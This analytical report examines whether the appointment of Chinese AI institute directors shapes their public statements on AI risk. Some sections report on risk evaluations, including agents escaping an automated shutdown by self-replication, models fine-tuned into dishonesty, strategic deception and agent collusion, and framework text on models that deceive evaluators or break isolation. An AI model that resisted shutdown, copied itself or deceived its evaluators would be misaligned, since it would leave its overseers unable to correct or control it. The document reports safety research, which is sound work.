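Two directors have served in national political bodies. Gao was a deputy to the 14th National People's Congress, China's legislature, whose term began in 2023. Zhu Songchun has been a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body, where he submitted a proposal calling advanced AI the "strategic commanding heights" of international competition. At Shanghai AI Lab, the lead scientist Qiao Yu is also a member, but no source lists Zhou as one.

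These seats give a director regular access to national officials, which helps an institute whose main sponsor is a city, but they do not give the director control over policy. Gao and Wang Jian are the only current directors with confirmed academician status, so scientific honours seem to follow a different pattern from political ones.

### Conflicts of interest

Company ties are the main drawback of recruiting directors from industry. Zhou is the clearest current case. His Tsinghua page lists Frontis.ai as a current position, and TsinghuaC3I's *Bowen Zhou*, a page from his research group updated in August 2026, still describes him as the company's founder. The company aims to advance AGI, which is also one of his research areas at the lab. He is also a vice chairman of the industry ministry's committee on AI standards, so he can influence rules that would affect the company and the lab.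 It is unclear whether he still manages Frontis.ai or owns part of it.

Wang Jian's tie to Alibaba is harder to assess. He became well known for his work there, and Alibaba was a founding funder of the lab he now runs, but no available source shows that he still has a job or shares at the company. In September 2026 he called DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models Hangzhou's gift to the world. This is poor evidence of favouritism, since many local leaders would praise the city's best-known models, but it shows why outsiders may find it hard to separate the lab's interests from the company's.

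The association can also hurt the company. In November 2026 the New York Times reported that Alibaba had co-founded a lab with ties to China's military, and described how a firm called Megaspeed ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba. Alibaba called the report "groundless", according to *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Professors can have company ties too. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and a vice director at BAAI, co-founded Zhipu AI, which the US government put on its Entity List in January 2025. The Party's rules on outside jobs very probably cover Zhejiang Lab's director, but any limits on the business interests of BAAI's leaders would have to come mainly from the institute's own charter.

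## Does the way directors are appointed shape what they say about AI risk?

The way directors get their posts seems to explain only a small part of what they say about AI risk. Governments helped found all five institutes, yet the directors talk about risk quite differently. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab and Gao Wen of Peng Cheng Lab have warned publicly about severe risks from advanced AI, while BIGAI's Zhu Songchun has talked more about competition with the United States. Wang Jian of Zhejiang Lab and Wang Zhongyuan of BAAI have much less on record about the subject.

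| Speaker | Date | Venue | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun | 2021 | Engineering journal | Risks from AGI |
| Gao Wen | 2023 | Party newspaper (reported) | Loss of control |
| BAAI figures | 2024 | International Dialogues on AI Safety, Beijing | Catastrophic misuse, loss of control |
| Gao Wen | July 2024 | World AI Conference, Shanghai | Technical failure, misuse, ethics |
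| Zhou Bowen | July 2024 | World AI Conference, Shanghai | Misuse, harm to society, loss of control |
| Zhou Bowen | December 2024 | Position paper | Catastrophic and existential risk |
| Zhu Songchun | January 2025 | Peking University forum and press interview | Mainly US dominance; safety in passing |
| Zhou Bowen | March 2026 | China Development Forum, Beijing | Governance in general terms |
| Wang Jian, Huang Tiejun | June 2026 | BAAI conference | AI agents at large scale |
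| Wang Zhongyuan | June 2026 | BAAI conference | Self-improving AI, largely as an opportunity |
| Zhou Bowen | July 2026 | Press interview, Shanghai | Misuse, AI turning on people |

Directors who talk about AI risk at international safety events are much easier to find than those who raise it in a local newspaper or a closed meeting. Finding no statement from a director is therefore weak evidence that the director is unconcerned.

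### Zhou Bowen's warnings

Zhou took a public position on AI risk almost as soon as he became director. On 5 July 2024, he gave the closing remarks at an AI safety forum at the World AI Conference. According to Concordia AI (2024), the AI safety organisation that hosted the forum, he warned that risks would grow as AI approached what he called "SuperAI", and named malicious use, systemic harm to society and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. MERICS's *Profile* reports that in his inaugural speech at the conference, Zhou also called for a larger share of AI investment to go to safety and compared AGI to nuclear fusion.

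His main idea is the "AI-45° Law", which he set out with three colleagues from the lab. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI-45° Law*, imagine a graph with an AI system's capability on one axis and its safety on the other. If both improve at the same rate, progress follows a 45-degree line. They argue that AI is now well below that line, because capability has grown much faster than safety. A "yellow line" marks early warnings, and a "red line" marks potentially catastrophic or irreversible dangers. They allow some deviation from 45 degrees, and they don't explain how to measure capability and safety on comparable scales, so the "law" is more a slogan and a research programme than a rule a regulator could enforce.

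Yang and colleagues took the red lines from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists. The red lines cover AI systems that copy or improve themselves without approval, seek power, help develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or deceive people.

### The lab's risk tests

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab tried to turn these ideas into measurements. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models from Chinese, American and French developers. For each threat, the researchers considered where someone might deploy a model, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible. They then sorted the models into green, yellow and red zones. Green models are suitable for routine use with monitoring, yellow ones need stronger safeguards, and developers should suspend development or deployment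 of red ones.

No model reached the red zone. The results varied by type of risk:

- **Cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research:** every model stayed in the green zone.
- **Self-replication and strategic deception:** most models were green, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were yellow.
- **Persuasion and manipulation:** most models were yellow.
- **Biological and chemical risks:** the researchers could not rule out that most models were yellow.

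They also tested whether groups of AI agents would collude in fraud, but did not assign this risk a zone. Newer models tended to have lower safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the work in February, using newer models in several tests and covering five areas of risk instead of seven. They found that fine-tuning a model on data with only 1–5% bad examples could make it dishonest in unrelated areas. In another experiment, AI agents had to keep an online service running while an automated process kept shutting down copies of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped by setting up a separate copy in 70% of runs, but 14 of the 21 model variants never did. The agents had instructions to keep the service available, so the experiment is better evidence of their ability to copy themselves than of any wish to survive. Liu and colleagues judged current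 risks "manageable" but called for closer monitoring.

Neither edition lists the lab's own InternLM among the models evaluated, a significant gap for a lab that both builds and tests models. The tests are a better guide to the lab's priorities than to Zhou's personal opinions, since his is the last of 36 names on the 2025 author list. He does seem to regard the work as partly his own, because his Tsinghua publications page includes it.

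### Gao Wen and BAAI

Gao was writing about AGI risks well before Zhou became a director. In 2021, when Gao already led Peng Cheng Lab, he co-wrote the paper *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites as evidence that he has been vocal about severe AI accidents. Huang Tiejun, then BAAI's director, also co-wrote the paper but apparently did not list BAAI as his affiliation, so it is better evidence of his own view than of the institute's.

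In 2023, Gao reportedly warned in a Party newspaper about loss of control over AI. According to Concordia AI, at the July 2024 forum he divided the risks of AGI into technical weaknesses, dangers from further progress, and ethical problems from both proper use and misuse. His remedies included interpretable models, technical standards and international cooperation.

BAAI has worked on AI risk mainly by bringing people together. It held an AI safety forum at its annual conference in 2023 and 2024, and it co-hosted the Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues. Participants there discussed "catastrophic or even existential risks" from misuse and loss of control, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. BAAI figures have also signed statements from the dialogues. Their signatures show that they were willing to put their names to a shared text, but are weaker evidence than a speech of which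 risks worry them most.

According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), some research scientists at Shanghai AI Lab later signed the dialogues' July 2025 statement, which warned that advanced AI may deceive people and escape their control.

### Zhu Songchun, Wang Jian and Wang Zhongyuan

Zhu's best-documented recent comments are from a lecture at Peking University on 11 January 2025 and an interview about it. He described the race to AGI as a "struggle to control the narrative" (Yuan 2025, *Song-Chun Zhu*). He thinks Americans have persuaded other countries that they cannot compete without huge amounts of data, computing power and chips, which draws investment to the United States and makes everyone else less confident. He wants China to develop AI from its own ideas and with less data.

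Safety came up only in connection with the Tong Test, Zhu's method for evaluating AGI. The test borrows from developmental tests for infants and assesses an AI system's values as well as its abilities. Yuan reports that it also offers solutions for AI safety, but gives no details. Yuan introduced Zhu by his post at Peking University and his seat on a national political advisory body, and did not mention BIGAI, so it is doubtful that Zhu was speaking for the institute.

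Wang Jian and Wang Zhongyuan both took part in discussions of risk at BAAI's June 2026 conference, but the press release carried by Barchart quotes neither of them on the subject. Wang Jian and Huang talked about the opportunities and dangers of using AI agents at large scale, and how people and AI might coexist. Wang Zhongyuan joined a panel that covered AI systems able to improve themselves, which many safety researchers think could lead to loss of control. The panellists agreed that such systems might speed up progress in AI. Conference press releases are likely to leave out the gloomier parts of a conversation, so this is weak evidence of what either man believes.

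### The double meaning of *anquan*

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, so a director who calls for more *anquan* could mean reliable models, protection from hackers, political stability or all of these. In September 2026 Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's former chairman, argued that the world spends far too little on keeping AI under control. Yicai Global translated his subject as "security" in *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026), although he was calling for more tests of both reliability and security.

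Official statements are even harder to interpret. In his July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference, Xi Jinping set the aim of making AI "safe, secure and controllable", in the translation by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. "Secure and controllable" has a long history in Chinese technology policy and several meanings, as Sinica Podcast discussed after the conference, so the phrase may not refer to loss of control, even though it sounds as if it does.

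*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) contains some disagreement about what officials now mean by "safety". Graylin reports that people close to the regulators still use the word mainly for security and control of information, and that Chinese AI companies pay little attention to loss of control. Triolo thinks the meaning is starting to widen and calls Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking. Both could be right if senior leaders and researchers have changed their language faster than regulators have changed their daily work.

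Zhou's warnings are fairly clear, because he names loss of control and his lab runs tests for self-replication. Gao's proposal to control the "value orientations" of AI models is less clear. It could mean making the models respect human values in general or making them follow the Party's values.

### Same sponsors, different messages

Institutes with the same sponsors don't always send the same message about AI risk. The most useful comparison is between BAAI and BIGAI, which share their main government sponsors. BAAI has helped to organise international discussion of catastrophic risk for years, while the comments that BIGAI's director, Zhu, made in January 2025 were mostly about Chinese self-reliance.

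The institutes' research may explain more of what their directors say about AI risk than the way they are appointed. BAAI trains large models and wants foreign scientists at its conference, so it has good reasons to discuss the risks that concern those scientists. Zhu doubts that large models alone will lead to AGI. That view gives him less reason to fear the next large model, though he does not make this argument in the interview.

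The comparison has two weaknesses. It sets several years of BAAI's activity against one lecture and interview by Zhu. Beijing may also want different things from the two institutes, such as international contacts from BAAI and an independent Chinese approach from BIGAI. If so, both directors could be following their sponsors' wishes.

Shanghai's wishes are easier to see. According to Concordia AI, a senior city official said at the July 2024 forum that Shanghai wanted a leading role in AI safety and would support researchers in the field. The city's Party secretary announced a declaration on global AI governance at the same conference. By July 2026 Shanghai also hosted the headquarters of a new intergovernmental AI organisation with 29 founding members. A city with these ambitions benefits from a director whom foreign safety researchers take seriously, so Zhou's warnings serve his sponsor's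 interests.

### When the director changes

Shanghai AI Lab was already working on safety before Zhou arrived. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes two of the lab's sets of tests: FLAMES, which checks whether models follow human values, and SALAD-Bench, which covers dangers such as help with biological and chemical weapons. Their first versions date from November 2023 and February 2024. Zhou gave this work a slogan and became a prominent spokesman for it, and the lab published its big risk reports under him. It is unclear what his predecessor, Tang Xiao'ou, said publicly about AI risk, so this comparison covers only the lab's research and not the two directors' opinions.

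At BAAI, too, AI safety was still on the conference programme in June 2026, after Wang Zhongyuan had replaced Huang. But Huang was chairman of the board by then and opened the conference, so his influence may have kept the subject on the programme.

The available record of Zhou's warnings about AI risk begins with his appointment as director, so it doesn't show whether the job shaped what he said. If he already held the same views when he worked at IBM and JD.com, Shanghai may have chosen him partly because of them. The job is more likely to have influenced his warnings if he first expressed those views as director.

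### When the audience changes

On 23 March 2026, Zhou spoke in Beijing at the China Development Forum, in a session on industrial uses of AI. According to GMT8 Press' *Zhou Bowen* (2026), he described three technical trends and made four recommendations: stronger general models, large industrial clusters to lower costs, an open market and, last, better governance. That short summary does not mention loss of control or red lines.

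His other activities in 2026 suggest that this was not a retreat under pressure, though it could look like one compared with his July 2024 speech. He was on the steering committee of Casper and Mindermann's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a report on AI safety, alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists who warn about advanced AI. Contributors gave their views as individuals. In July 2026 he told 范 and 江 that AI might be like a tiger cub that looks sweet when small but may turn on people once grown. He also compared AI development to climbing a mountain, where each step up needs safe footing, but added that nobody should stop climbing for the sake of safety.

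Zhou seems to adjust his emphasis to his audience, as most public figures do. He talks about loss of control at safety forums and about costs at industry sessions. Triolo describes his talk at the July 2026 World AI Conference as an engineer's account of how to test models and agents throughout their development.

### The Party's line, careers and personal conviction

National policy has moved closer to the views of the directors who warn about AI. A Chinese standards committee included loss of human control in its first AI safety framework in September 2024. The third version, published in September 2026, lists models that deceive evaluators, bypass safeguards or break out of isolation, according to Zheng Youde's *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese financial press. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported the same month that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss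 of control.

But Gao's paper came out three years before the first framework, and Zhou's speech came two months before it, so the directors were not simply repeating this line. Scientists may have influenced officials. Gao briefed the Politburo on AI in 2018, and Zheng Nanning, who briefed it in April 2025, warned publicly three months later that self-improving AI could go beyond human control.

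The official line may affect how directors talk about risk more than whether they talk about it. Zhou's 45-degree law fits with the Party's formula of coordinating development and security, and an official from China's main economic planning agency praised it in July 2025. In his 2026 interview, Zhou praised the leadership for keeping to that formula and contrasted this with policy swings in the United States. His lab's framework goes further than the formula because it would require developers to suspend work on a model in the red zone, though this requirement has not yet been tested.

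Career background is a poor guide to what the directors say about AI risk. Of the three from industry, only Zhou has a substantial record of warning about it. Among the professors, Zhu Songchun emphasizes quite different things in public than Gao and Huang do.

Zhang Hongjiang's call for more spending on AI safety in September 2026 may have reflected personal conviction, though conviction is hard to measure. He was speaking as an investor and was no longer BAAI's chair, so he didn't need to please its sponsors. Investors also usually have more to gain from rapid progress than from caution.

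### How free are the directors to speak?

Directors plausibly face limits on what they say about AI risk. Their sponsors control their budgets and, at some institutes, can replace them without cause. *Anquan* (safety or security) includes political security, so a speech about AI risk can stray into sensitive territory. According to Graylin and colleagues, Chinese authorities in 2026 were still focused on whether AI-generated content follows state rules. Concordia AI reported in *AI Safety in China #24* that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could escape human control but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. These priorities give a director who wants influence good reason to talk about subjects other than AI risk.

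Even so, officials tolerate warnings about loss of control, and sometimes reward them. The Party's press reportedly printed Gao's warnings. Shanghai has reportedly backed a separate AI safety laboratory, though its budget and powers are unclear. Premier Li Qiang told the 2025 World AI Conference that humanity should always control AI.

Directors are allowed to discuss the risk, but in the statements described here, none of them criticises a Chinese AI policy or asks the government to halt a Chinese project. American researchers fairly often make such demands of their own government and companies. The directors may be holding back, or they may agree with their government that AI is, in the words of CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), "a powerful but governable technology".

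None of these accounts documents a sponsor or Party body censoring a director or telling one what to say about AI risk. Such instructions would probably stay private, and a director who knows what the sponsors want may never need them. Nobody can isolate the effect of appointment, because there are only five institutes and their directors differ in sponsor, career, research and audience.
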